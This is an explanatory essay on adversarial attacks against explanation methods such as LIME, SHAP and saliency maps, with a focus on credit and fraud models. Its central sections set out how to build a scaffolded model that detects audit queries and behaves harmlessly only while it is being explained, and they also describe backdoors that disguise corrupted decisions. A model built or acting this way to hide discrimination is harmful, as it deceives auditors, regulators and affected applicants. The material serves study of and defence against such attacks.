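# Adversarial attacks on explanations and model integrity in explainable AI, and what they mean for financial models

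## How a model's decisions are explained, and what can be tampered with

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of machine learning that develops methods for showing why a model gave a particular output. Banks and lenders use these methods to tell an applicant why a model refused a loan, to tell an investigator why it flagged a payment, and to satisfy supervisors that the bank understands its own systems. Since 2017, researchers have shown that someone who controls part of the process can make these explanations misleading while barely changing the model's decisions. They have also altered models in ways that leave the explanations looking normal.

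A credit model is a function f that takes a list x of facts about an applicant, called features (income, debt, number of late payments), and returns a risk score f(x), usually the estimated probability that the applicant will default. The lender refuses applicants who score above some cut-off. A training program adjusts f until its scores fit the record of past loans.

In logistic regression, the traditional kind of credit model, each feature has one fixed weight, and a loan officer can read the reasons for a refusal off the weights. Lenders turn to more complex models for accuracy. According to *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a decade of benchmarks consistently shows that ensembles of decision trees, which combine the outputs of many small if-then charts, beat both single models and neural networks on typical credit data. They do outperform logistic regression, but not overwhelmingly.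 However, nobody can follow the calculations in these complex models. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell trained a small neural network to predict law students' grades from three features, and even this network had 941 weights.

People call such a model a black box. The phrase also covers models whose owners keep the workings secret, and models in banking are often opaque for both reasons. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, cites a British survey in which half the financial firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from third parties.

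A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces afterwards. A local explanation explains one output, such as an applicant's score of 0.60, while a global explanation describes the model's behaviour over many applicants. Refused customers mostly want local explanations, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues observe that developers, validators and regulators care more about global ones.

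### The main methods

For a smooth model, the simplest explanation is the gradient, ∇f(x), which gives the rate at which the score changes as each feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Integrated gradients, a refinement, adds up these rates along a straight line from a reference case to the applicant. Neither method works on tree ensembles, because their scores are flat between sudden jumps. Lenders who use trees can use methods that need only the model's outputs. The best known are LIME and SHAP, which both produce a feature attribution, a number for each feature's contribution to the output.

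Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME. The program makes many altered copies of the applicant's record, often several thousand, and obtains the model's score for each. It then fits a simple model, usually a linear one with a few features, to those scores, and gives more weight to copies that resemble the applicant. Formally, LIME looks for the simple model h that minimises

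L(f, h, πₓ) + Ω(h), where L = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − h(z))²

Here z is an altered copy and πₓ(z) is its weight, which shrinks with distance from x. L therefore measures how poorly h approximates f near the applicant. Ω(h) penalises complexity; in the original experiments it capped the number of features h could use. The explanation consists of the weights h gives to its features.

The method can expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a text classifier that distinguished messages about atheism from messages about Christianity with 94% accuracy, and found that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either topic. But h imitates f only near the case being explained, and features that matter for one applicant may not matter for another. Many of the altered copies are also off-distribution inputs, artificial cases unlike any the model receives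 in real use.

SHAP comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a shared cost among players. The features take the place of the players and the score takes the place of the cost. The share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. There are n features in total and |S| in S, and v(S) is the score when only the features in S have the applicant's values. The first bracket is the fraction of all possible orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. The second is what feature i adds to the score when it joins S. The formula therefore averages what i adds when the features are added one at a time, over every possible order.

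This can be done by hand with two features. Suppose a model estimates default risk at 0.10 for an applicant with neither high debt nor late payments, 0.20 with high debt only, 0.30 with late payments only, and 0.60 with both. An applicant with both wants to know why their estimated risk is 0.60 rather than 0.10.

| Order | High debt adds | Late payments add |
|---|---|---|
| Debt first | 0.10 | 0.40 |
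| Late payments first | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Debt gets 0.20 and late payments 0.30, which sum to the 0.50 difference. On its own, debt would add 0.10 and late payments 0.20. The other 0.20 appears only when they occur together, and the rule splits it evenly between them. The calculation uses all four scores, three of which describe someone other than this applicant. A model that gave different scores in those three cases would therefore produce a different explanation of the same 0.60.

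Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call this version Baseline Shapley, where an absent feature takes the value it has in one reference case. The scores depend heavily on that reference case. If it is someone who already has high debt but no late payments, the same applicant's debt gets 0 and the late payments get 0.40. SHAP programs usually average over many reference cases, called the background data. They also have to estimate the scores, because the number of feature sets doubles with every added feature. With 16 features, the formula requires 32,768 sets per feature.

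Lundberg and Lee showed that, among explanations that add up contributions, only the Shapley rule meets three reasonable conditions. The contributions must sum to the score, a missing feature must contribute zero, and a feature's contribution must not shrink when its effect grows. Sundararajan and Najmi object that this uniqueness means little, because someone must first decide what "missing" means, and different choices give very different results. One variant fills in missing features by averaging over training cases that share the applicant's known values. When they applied it to a linear diabetes model that ignored seven of its ten features, it gave non-zero attributions to the ignored ones. A lender using this variant could therefore seem to rely on a characteristic that its model never uses.

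A counterfactual explanation takes another route and states the smallest change to a case that would have changed the decision. In the standard example, from Wachter and colleagues, a lender refuses someone who earns £30,000 and would have accepted the same person at £45,000. To find such a statement, a program searches for an altered case x′ that minimises

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is the desired score and d the distance from the real case. The program raises λ until the score comes close enough to y′. Much depends on d. The recommended version divides the change in each feature by that feature's typical spread, which makes pounds and late payments comparable. When the same researchers used a cruder distance on their law-school model, some counterfactuals called for grade averages of 8.4 and −1.6, which no student can have.

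A refusal usually has several counterfactuals, and each reveals only part of what the decision depends on. In the law-school data, a counterfactual that changed a black student's race showed that race affected the predicted grade, but one that left race unchanged would not have shown whether it did. Searching for a counterfactual is also nearly the same as an attacker's search for an adversarial example, an input altered slightly so that the model gets it wrong.

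Finally, a surrogate model is a simple model built to imitate the complex one and presented as its explanation. Surrogates are usually tested for fidelity, the share of cases on which the two models give the same decision. Fidelity is easy to mistake for faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation identifies what drives the output. For example, where postcode is closely correlated with race, a surrogate that uses postcode can match nearly every decision of a model that uses race without showing that the model uses race.

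### What an attacker can change

Every method above takes a model and some data and returns an explanation. Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, write this as g(f, x), where g is the explanation method, f the model and x the input, or as g(f, X) when the explanation covers a whole dataset X. An attacker can change any part of this expression. In a bank, they might edit an application form (x), hand-pick the background cases (X), retrain the scoring model (f) or substitute a different report (g). The survey describes the ten most common attacks in these terms.

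| Attack | What the attacker changes | What stays about the same | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | One input | The prediction | The explanation |
| Data poisoning by biased sampling | The data behind the explanation | The model | The explanation |
| Data poisoning in training | The training data, and so the model | No stated condition | The explanation |
| Backdoor, "fooling" | Training data, model and input | The prediction | The explanation |
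| Backdoor, "red herring" | Training data, model and input | Nothing | Prediction and explanation |
| Backdoor, "full disguise" | Training data, model and input | The explanation | The prediction |
| Model manipulation | The model's internal weights | Predictions across the data | Explanations across the data |
| Adversarial model, against local explanations | The whole model | Predictions on real cases | Some explanations |
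| Adversarial model, against fairness measures | The whole model | Predictions on real cases | The fairness figure |
| Trust manipulation | The explanation | The model, and the explanation's agreement with it | The reasons people see |

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a particular input pattern triggers. Baniecki and Biecek classify 23 studies by what the attack changes. Thirteen change only the data, six only the model, three both, and one the explanation. These proportions reflect what researchers found convenient to study, often image classifiers, and are a poor guide to where a bank is exposed.

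The third column of the table matters most for detection, because an attack that changes the wrong thing will be noticed. *SoK*, Noppel and Wressnegger's systematic review of the field, gives precise conditions for avoiding this. An altered input must lie within a small distance of the original. An altered model must pass one of two tests before anyone will deploy it. The weaker test requires that its accuracy fall by no more than a small margin, while the stronger requires it to make the same decisions as the original in nearly all cases, including the mistakes. The second test is much stricter, because two models can each misjudge 10 of the same 100 applicants and still disagree about 20 of them if the mistakes fall on different people.

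An attacker who controls the whole system has an easier task. Noppel and Wressnegger point out that such an attacker can use the original model for the decisions and take the explanations from somewhere else. The decisions then match the original model's exactly. Comparing models also requires a clean original, which a supervisor who arrives after the tampering may never have seen.

### Accident, manipulation and corrupted decisions

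An explanation can look strange even when no one has tampered with it. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran SHAP twice on the same model and the same refused applicant, from a public set of about 1,000 German loan cases. In the first run, the top three reasons were credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration. In the second, they were savings, checking account status and credit history. The model's prediction had high confidence and was the same both times. The only difference was that SHAP drew new samples, using 100 background cases each time, a number common in SHAP's own tutorials.

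The same thing happened across several datasets and kinds of model. Remedies that needed little computation were imperfect. Summarising the background data into clusters, for example, made the runs agree more closely, but the results could differ greatly from those obtained with the full training data. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025), a study of Taiwanese credit card defaults, found that the strongest and weakest features kept steady ranks from model to model, while the ranks of those in the middle varied. The study used only one dataset and one type of model. LIME's explanations also vary between runs because it too draws random samples. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) notes that different methods often disagree about the same prediction.

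When explanations vary by chance, the remedy is to use more computation, repeat the runs and report how much the results vary. But a dishonest lender can also exploit this variation and blame chance for a convenient explanation. Someone who runs SHAP ten times and files the most flattering result has manipulated the explanation without changing the model or the data. More elaborate manipulation also changes the explanation to suit somebody while leaving the decisions the same. Repeated runs may not reveal it, because a manipulated explanation can be stable from run to run.

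In a separate type of attack, the attacker tries to make the model give the wrong output, such as approving a bad loan or a stolen card. In slides for the US standards agency NIST, Vassilev calls this an integrity violation. Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Meets Wall Street*, count 17 types of attack on financial AI across training, everyday use and later monitoring. The explanation for a corrupted decision may still be accurate. If a fraudster has trained a model to treat a certain kind of merchant as safe, an accurate attribution will show the merchant type as the reason for approval, and a reviewer who knows the business may notice the problem. Some attackers therefore also make the explanation look ordinary, which the table lists as "full disguise".

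### Who could tamper, and with what

The lender can tamper with more than any other party. It chooses the model and the background data, runs the explanation program and writes the letter to the applicant. If it computes the explanations in-house, it controls every term in g(f, X). In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) assume a lender with less control, one that wants to deploy a biased model but must let customers and regulators submit cases to it and run their own explanation tools on the answers. That lender controls only the model, f, but can still deceive them.

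Model vendors hold the training data and the model before any bank sees them, and some may also supply the explanation software. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that vendors may decline on proprietary grounds to say how their models work, which makes independent validation difficult. A bank may then pass on a misleading explanation in good faith. The bank may also be the victim of an insider, and what that person can tamper with depends on their job. A data engineer can edit training records, a developer can alter the model, and an analyst who prepares a file for the auditors can choose which cases go into it.

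Applicants control only x, their own details, and they want a different decision, so a changed explanation is of little use to them. An accurate explanation may be useful, since applicants can learn from a counterfactual what to improve or, if they are dishonest, what to misstate.

Fraudsters also start with influence over x, but they can open many accounts, send many transactions, and watch which ones go through. Over time they gain some influence over X and f as well, because banks retrain fraud models on recent activity, which includes the transactions fraudsters planted. Zeng and colleagues stress that attackers in finance often work through such legitimate channels and don't need to break into anything. It is hard for outsiders to establish how often these attacks succeed, because banks' data and systems are proprietary and researchers can rarely reproduce the conditions.

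## The first attacks, on image classifiers, and why the weakness was recognised late

Researchers first attacked the explanations of image classifiers, neural networks that name the object in a picture. To explain such a network, a program scores each pixel's importance and displays the scores as a heat map, or saliency map. The map is a feature attribution in which the features are pixels instead of income and debt. According to Baniecki and Biecek, the first attack came from Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017). In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, they altered pictures too slightly for people to notice. The network still named the same object, but the saliency map highlighted something else.

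### Changing the explanation and keeping the prediction

The attacker looks for a change δ to the picture x that will

maximise D( g(f, x), g(f, x + δ) )

subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i, with the same predicted class for x + δ as for x

As before, g(f, x) is the explanation. D measures how far apart two explanations are, and ε caps the change to any one pixel. Ghorbani and colleagues tried three versions of D. One lowered the importance of the pixels that had ranked highest, one moved the centre of the importance map as far as possible, and one concentrated importance in a region the attacker chose. They used the third to move the highlighted area of one picture from a truck to a cloud above it, and the network still recognised the truck.

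They tested the first two versions on 512 correctly classified photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection. They explained each prediction with the simple gradient, with integrated gradients and with DeepLIFT, which passes the score back through the network layer by layer and compares it with the score for a reference picture. They mainly measured how many of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000.

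Even when the pixel values were only shifted up or down at random, by 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255, fewer than 30% of the top pixels still ranked among the top under any of the three methods. Deliberate attacks with changes of the same size did far more damage, and integrated gradients resisted them best. The random result overstates what a viewer would notice, though, because the map usually kept its general shape.

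The same weakness affects explanations that point to training examples. Influence functions estimate which training pictures most influenced a prediction, much as a lender might justify a refusal by pointing to similar borrowers who defaulted. In a test on 200 pictures of roses and sunflowers, an attack left on average only two of the original five most influential training pictures in the top five. In one case, the network's confidence that a picture showed a sunflower increased, while the training pictures used to explain the prediction changed from sunflowers to pink and red roses.

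Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and chose the entire new explanation in advance. They gave a picture of a dog the saliency map of a cat, and they made another map spell out "this explanation was manipulated". They repeated the attack on 100 pictures for each of six explanation methods. The predicted class never changed, and the network's outputs typically moved by around a thousandth. Three other network designs gave comparable results.

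### Why the gradient can swing

A gradient shows the direction in which a score rises fastest. It does not depend on how high the score is, so two inputs with the same score can have very different gradients. Inputs with the same score are like points on a contour line on a map, and the gradient always points at right angles to that line. The gradient therefore keeps its direction where the line is straight, but turns a long way over a short step where the line bends sharply, even though the score stays the same.

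Suppose a lender's risk score is the larger of two ratings, one for debt and one for late payments. An applicant rated 0.501 for debt and 0.500 for late payments scores 0.501, and the gradient attributes everything to debt. Swapping the two ratings changes each by 0.001 and leaves the score at 0.501, but the gradient then attributes everything to late payments. The contour has a right-angled corner between these two points. Many neural networks consist of units called ReLUs, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero, and the contours of these networks have many such corners.

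For networks with rounded corners, Dombrowski and colleagues proved a limit on how far the explanation can move:

‖g(f, p) − g(f, q)‖ ≤ |λ| · d(p, q)

Here p and q are two nearby inputs with the same score, and g is the gradient scaled to length 1. λ is the sharpest curvature of the contour in the neighbourhood, and d is the distance from p to q along the contour. A nearly flat contour therefore guarantees a stable explanation, but a winding one guarantees little, because two pictures that look alike can lie far apart along it.

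Ghorbani and colleagues also attribute the weakness to the shape of the network's surface, and they maintain that the explanation methods are not broken. In the lending example, both attributions are correct, because a small increase in the larger rating raises the score and a small increase in the smaller one does not. But neither attribution is much use to the applicant, who has two problems of almost equal size. *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples* (Vadillo, Santana and Lozano, 2021) reports a rival account, which attributes the weakness to a gap between the explanation and the prediction it is supposed to explain.

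The geometry also shows which credit models these attacks threaten. A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so these attacks cannot change its explanation. In logistic regression, altering an applicant's details scales the whole gradient but doesn't change the ranking of the features. Tree ensembles have no useful gradient to attack. Neural networks are exposed, but the image experiments probably exaggerate the danger to credit models. In the simplest case that Ghorbani and colleagues analysed, many tiny changes add up, and if the weights are of similar size, their combined effect grows with the square root of the number of inputs. The square root is about 390 for a typical ImageNet picture, which has about 150,000 inputs, and about 4.5 for an application form with 20 features. In the experiments, smaller pictures were harder to attack. Altered applications are also easier to catch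 than altered pictures, because anyone can check the income in the file, while a slight change to a pixel is invisible.

### Defences and their costs

Sharp corners cause the trouble, so one remedy is to round them off before computing the explanation. Dombrowski and colleagues replaced each ReLU with a smooth curve when computing explanations, but kept the original network for decisions. An older method, SmoothGrad, computes explanations for many copies of the input with random noise added, then averages them. In the lending example, either method would assign about half the importance to debt and half to late payments, before and after the swap.

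In the experiments, both methods recovered the original map from a manipulated picture. They were also fairly resistant to attackers who knew about the smoothing and targeted the smoothed explanation directly, although manipulation was still possible. The smooth curve requires only one pass through the network, while SmoothGrad usually takes 10 to 50. With either method, the explanation no longer exactly describes the model that makes the decisions.

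Another defence averages the results of several explanation methods. Baniecki and Biecek describe a test by Rieger and Hansen in which an attack succeeded against one method, while the average of three others stayed closer to the original. This defence requires running every method. It also relies on the attacker having targeted only one, and an attack on one gradient-based method can fool others that also use gradients. Averaging also hides disagreement between the methods, which a reviewer might have taken as a sign that something was wrong.

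Developers can also train the network to have stable explanations. Chen and colleagues did this by adding a penalty whenever a small change to the input altered the integrated gradients. *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification* (2020) notes that an ordinary adversarial example, which changes the predicted class, also weakens the evidence the explanation shows for the true class and strengthens the evidence for the false one. Penalising both effects worked better than Chen's method and took less computation, according to Baniecki and Biecek, and it also made the predictions harder to attack. But these methods require retraining the model, which a bank usually cannot do if it bought the model finished. If it can retrain, it must then validate a model that may decide some cases differently.

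The newest defences guarantee mathematically that no manipulated explanation exists within a stated range of inputs or model weights. Wicker and colleagues tested theirs on credit and income data as well as on images. The guarantee does not cover inputs outside the range, and it establishes only that the explanation is stable, not that it is correct.

All four defences help an honest party who computes an explanation from an input that someone else may have altered. A lender that wants a misleading explanation can choose not to use them.

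### An attack that needs no access to the model

An attacker needs access to a model's internals to compute gradients. *EXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, November 2025) presents an attack that needs only the model's predictions and explanations. The attack takes a second image, from the class the model considered next most likely, and faintly blends that image's most important pixels into the original. It does this in a single step, without a long search.

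They compared the result with random noise of corresponding strength on two networks, ResNet-18 and the newer ViT-B16. The figures below are for a version of SHAP built for neural networks, at the faintest blending they tried. The change is the sum of all differences between the two maps as a share of the original map, so it can exceed 100%.

| Network | Share of important pixels used | Change from the attack | Change from noise |
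|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B16 | 5% | 54% | 23% |
| ViT-B16 | 40% | 106% | 52% |
| ResNet-18 | 5% | 27% | 29% |
| ResNet-18 | 40% | 60% | 49% |

In all four cases, the network's confidence in its original answer moved by less than 2 percentage points on average. The attack clearly works on ViT-B16. On ResNet-18, noise did slightly better than the attack when few pixels were changed, which is when the change is hardest to spot. The attack is new in that it takes a single step. Pesce and colleagues also present its not needing access to the model's internals as an advance, but Baniecki and Biecek had already listed two attacks on image explanations that work by trial and error without such access. Pesce and colleagues expect the method to carry over to tabular data, but they tested it only on images.

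### Why recognition came late

Researchers found the weakness quickly, publishing the first attack in 2017, within months of SHAP. That November, Kindermans and colleagues published another way to change an explanation without changing the prediction. They shifted every input by a constant and adjusted the network to cancel the shift. Yet in February 2019, *Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research* still listed the belief that saliency maps are robust among the field's common misconceptions, and researchers in finance took even longer to pay attention.

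The weakness was recognised late partly because developers used explanation methods to find faults in their own models, and so had no reason to deceive themselves. This explains why the inventors of LIME and SHAP built in no protection against a dishonest user. It explains less about the years after 2017, because the first attack paper already mentions a lender and a borrower who both want to know why a model classifies someone as a credit risk. Even so, Vadillo and colleagues complained in 2021 that people who designed or attacked explanation methods often ignored who would read the explanation, even though deceiving an applicant takes a different attack from deceiving an analyst who is looking for bias.

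Security researchers, meanwhile, were studying predictions. They had known since 2013 that invisible changes to an image could make a classifier give the wrong answer, but four years passed before anyone used the technique against explanations. Most of that delay arose because two of the three attribution methods in the first attack, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, were themselves new in 2017. The third, the simple gradient, had been available throughout.

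A deeper difficulty is that an engineer can check a prediction against the true label, but has no correct explanation to check a saliency map against, so people judged the maps by eye. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, showed how unreliable this was. In one test they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. In another they trained a network on shuffled labels, which it memorised but which left it only able to guess on new pictures. If a saliency map reflects what a network has learned, it should change greatly in both tests.

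The simple gradient passed, and so did GradCAM, which produces a coarser heat map from one of the network's later layers. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals, failed because its maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using any model. With integrated gradients, the randomising soon scrambled which pixels counted for or against the prediction, but a viewer could still make out the bird in the picture and might have taken the map for a good explanation. Adebayo and colleagues compare this to a medical tool that cannot be explaining the diagnoses, because its explanations stay the same after someone assigns the diagnoses to the scans at random.

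*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objected that the test's outcome depends on the pictures used. When each picture contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation also passed and highlighted the right object. The original test may therefore have been too harsh on it, since a picture of one object on a plain background has little else for a map to highlight. But the experimenters had to build special pictures to know what a good map should show, which confirms the underlying problem.

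These tests give some support to both sides of the dispute over what causes the weakness. Smoothing the network repairs manipulated gradient maps, which supports the geometric account. A map that stays much the same when the network's weights are destroyed does not reflect the prediction, as the rival account holds. The tests also suggest some caution about smoothing. Dombrowski and colleagues noticed that heavy smoothing made gradient maps look more like those of guided backpropagation and some other methods, so a more stable explanation may also reveal less about the model.

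The first attack came a year before the randomisation tests, so the lack of a correct explanation did not delay it. An attacker needs only to compare the explanations before and after the attack. But the lack of a correct explanation probably did delay recognition of the weakness, because a reader who sees one plausible explanation has no reason to suspect another. Baniecki and Biecek summarise an experiment by Schneider and colleagues in which 140 people gave 3,500 judgements on whether a model had understood the sentiment of film reviews. Manipulated explanations deceived many of the participants.

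The motive for deception also grew. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues already hoped that explanations could help satisfy regulators. The EU's data protection law took effect that year, and Yeo, van der Heever and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Review on Financial Explainable AI*, read it as giving people a right to ask for an explanation of an automated decision. In February 2019, *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* predicted that the incentive to fool explanations would increase as complex models spread. It considered an attacker who alters the model, as did Slack and colleagues in 2020. This sequence fits the idea that researchers began to worry about dishonest model owners once explanations started to count as evidence. But a stronger motive should have made banks and their supervisors more alert, so it cannot explain why finance was slow.

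Pesce and colleagues suggest that people ignored the attacks because most required access to the model, which made them seem impractical. This may be true of attacks by outsiders, but a lender always has access to its own model. A better reason for finance to ignore them was that the early attacks targeted neural networks that classify images, while lenders mostly explained tabular data and often used tree ensembles. That reason no longer applied after Slack and colleagues fooled LIME and SHAP on loan records in 2020.

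Three years later, the review by Yeo and colleagues covered 69 papers on explainable AI in finance and closed with seven challenges for the field, none of which was deliberate manipulation. The closest was over-reliance, the tendency of data scientists to take SHAP's charts at face value, but the concern there was with explanations that are inaccurate by accident. The review discusses security mostly as the risk that explanations might leak customers' private data or help a competitor copy a lender's model. It also credits two studies with using LIME to detect discriminatory features, the kind of check that Slack and colleagues had defeated. In the same year, Baniecki and Biecek surveyed more than 50 papers on attacks and defences. Gianmarco Mengaldo, who co-wrote the finance review, later co-wrote *EXIAA*.

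The 2026 survey by Zeng and colleagues approaches finance from the security side, and none of the attacks it lists targets an explanation. They treat explainability (whether people can interpret a model's outputs) and robustness (whether the model withstands attack) as separate questions, and they observe that a model can be explainable yet fragile. Neither question covers attacks on the explanation itself. Two surveys are not enough to establish what bank staff know, but a validator who used them as checklists would not have found manipulated explanations on either.

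## A credit model that behaves differently when it is being explained

Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a lender can hide discrimination from LIME and SHAP without altering either program. Both programs submit artificial cases to the model and record its output. Many of these cases differ enough from real applications that a classifier can learn to tell them apart. A lender can therefore build a scaffolded model, which makes biased decisions on real applications and harmless ones on the artificial cases. The explanation then describes the harmless decisions instead of the ones applicants receive. Volkswagen did much the same with software in its diesel cars that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them.

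### How the switch changes the explanation

In the earlier Shapley example, SHAP created two mixed cases to compare an applicant who had high debt and late payments with a reference person who had neither. The lender would need to alter only the scores of those two mixed cases.

| Case | Original score | Altered score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither problem (the reference person) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| High debt only (mixed case) | 0.20 | 0.60 |
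| Late payments only (mixed case) | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Both problems (the applicant) | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Debt now adds 0.50 in either order, and late payments add nothing. SHAP therefore attributes the whole difference to debt, instead of 0.20 to debt and 0.30 to late payments as before. The estimated risk is still 0.60 for the applicant and 0.10 for the reference person. If the second feature were the applicant's sex instead of late payments, the lender would appear to ignore it.

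The lender could not do this undetected with only two features, because many real people have high debt and no late payments, and they would get the altered scores too. With 20 features, it is easier to tell SHAP's artificial applicants from real ones. For example, if SHAP gives a 23-year-old the work history of a 60-year-old, the resulting application may list a job that began before the applicant was born.

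Slack and colleagues write the scaffolded model as

e(x) = f(x) if x looks like a real case, and ψ(x) otherwise

Here f is the biased model, and ψ is a harmless one that ignores the sensitive attribute and decides by another feature, the decoy. A separate classifier, the detector, tells real records from altered copies, which turns out to be easy. When Slack and colleagues plotted real criminal records with the copies LIME makes of them, the two groups were spread very differently.

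If the detector never makes a mistake, the Shapley formula shows how little of the bias is left for SHAP to find. Every mixed case gets its score from ψ, and only the applicant's complete record gets its score from f. The two models can therefore differ only at the last step, when the final feature completes the real record. Each of the n features comes last in 1/n of the orders, so

φᵢ(e) = φᵢ(ψ) + [f(x) − ψ(x)] / n

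This assumes that the background cases, which were averages of similar records in the experiments, also look artificial. The sensitive attribute has φᵢ(ψ) = 0 because ψ ignores it, so its attribution is only the second term, which is the same for every feature. That term is zero when f and ψ agree about the applicant. If the model outputs 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, and the application has 20 features, the term is at most 0.05.

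LIME reveals even less, because it fits its simple model to thousands of altered copies of the input, all scored by ψ. In one example from the criminal records, the attack changed the weight on race from −0.42 to 0 and the weight on the decoy from 0 to 0.42.

### What the experiments found

Slack and colleagues tested the attack on three public datasets. COMPAS covers 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida, whom a commercial program had scored for their risk of reoffending. Communities and Crime describes 1,994 American communities, and German Credit describes 1,000 loan applicants. In each case the biased model used only the sensitive attribute. The credit model classed every man as a good customer and every woman as a bad one, and its decoy was the loan payment as a share of income. For the other two datasets, the decoys were random features with no connection to race.

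They tested the attack on a tenth of each dataset, which they had kept out of training. The table shows how often the attack removed the sensitive attribute from first place in the explanation. The last column shows how often the model built against SHAP made the same decision as the biased original.

| Dataset | Sensitive attribute | LIME, one decoy | SHAP, one decoy | SHAP, two decoys | Same decisions |
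|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Race | 100% | 84% | 67% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | Share of white residents | 100% | 100% | 71% | 75% |
| German Credit | Sex | 91% | 85% | Not tested | 80% |

With two decoys, LIME ranked both ahead of race in nearly every case. SHAP was harder to fool with two decoys than with one, because its contributions must add up to the score. When ψ depends on two features together, SHAP divides the contribution between them, so the sensitive attribute more often ranks first.

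The last column shows the attack's main weakness. The models built against LIME matched all of the original's decisions, but those built against SHAP matched only 75% to 91%. When the detector misclassifies a real person as an artificial case, the decoy decides that person's application. The German test group had 100 people, so about 20 of them would have received a different decision. Since 69% of the applicants are men, a model that approved everyone would have matched about 69 of the 100 decisions, which is not much worse. A scaffold this inaccurate would fail the stricter of the two tests for a tampered model, which requires nearly all decisions to stay the same.

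These figures depend on the set-up, though. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, repeated the attack against SHAP and matched 83% of the decisions on German Credit, the hardest of the three datasets, 91% to 93% on COMPAS, and 97% to 99% on Communities and Crime. The low figure of 75% is therefore weak evidence of what a careful attacker could achieve.

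The attack's success depends on how well the detector recognizes artificial cases. Slack and colleagues built detectors of varying quality for COMPAS and graded them by F1 score, which combines the share of artificial cases a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect detector scores 1. The attack did not fool LIME until the F1 score reached about 0.8, but then it worked almost completely. It began to affect SHAP at about 0.45, but the effect grew gradually, and only a very accurate detector hid race completely.

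An auditor gains little by changing the settings of LIME or SHAP. The attack on LIME worked equally well over a wide range of neighbourhood sizes and with another measure of distance. The attack on SHAP was designed for an auditor who summarises the background data in 10 clusters, but it worked equally well with 5 or 15. Switching programs helped more, because models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, and models built to fool SHAP had varying success against LIME. If the two programs give different results for the importance of sex, an auditor has a reason to look further, although their results often differ for models that were not built to deceive too.

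The bias in these experiments was also extreme. Anyone who compared approval rates would catch a lender that approved every man and refused every woman, without needing an explanation program. No lender could make money with such a model either. A realistic model would use sex as one feature among many, and the experiments do not show how well a scaffold would hide that. A smaller bias leaves less to conceal, but it is also harder for the defences to detect.

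The lender could also do something simpler, such as dropping sex from the model and using features closely correlated with it. Slack and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such correlations make discrimination hard to detect even in a completely transparent model. The scaffold is useful mainly to a lender that wants to use the sensitive attribute directly and lets outsiders submit cases but not read the code. A bank's own validators can usually inspect a model built in-house, and would find the detector and second model inside it. They might not be able to inspect a vendor's model.

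### What German Credit can show about lending

German Credit is the only lending dataset in the original experiments, and researchers have also used it to test most of the defences. The University of California, Irvine, has held it in a public collection since 1994, so the loans are more than 30 years old. The records include account status, credit history, employment and the purpose of the loan, and they label each applicant a good or bad customer. A lender normally learns which label applies only after making a loan, so the data probably leave out refused applicants, who are the people most likely to ask for an explanation. Three in ten customers are labelled bad, a proportion few lenders could survive, so the sample is unlikely to resemble an ordinary loan book.

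The experiment was also small, with only 100 people in the test group. At that size, a success rate of 85% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so the gap between 91% for LIME and 85% for SHAP could easily be chance. The experiment used applicants' records, but its biased model was a one-line rule about sex, not a credit model in any ordinary sense.

The attack works on German Credit, whose loan records mix numbers and categories as real lenders' data does. That result doesn't establish how well a scaffold would work around a modern model with hundreds of features, or whether any lender has built one. Most of the defences were also tested on the same 1,000 applicants, usually along with the same two criminal-justice datasets, so agreement among their results is weaker evidence than the number of papers suggests.

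### More realistic artificial cases

The most direct defence is to make the artificial cases harder to detect. *Improving LIME Robustness with Smarter Locality Sampling* (Saito, Chua and colleagues, 2020) does this for LIME with a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks in which one invents records and the other tries to tell them from real ones. Training improves both until the invented records are hard to distinguish. The second network does the same job as the attacker's detector, so the method trains the artificial cases to evade that kind of detection. On three real datasets, the improved LIME identified biased scaffolded models more accurately than the ordinary version, with explanations of comparable quality.

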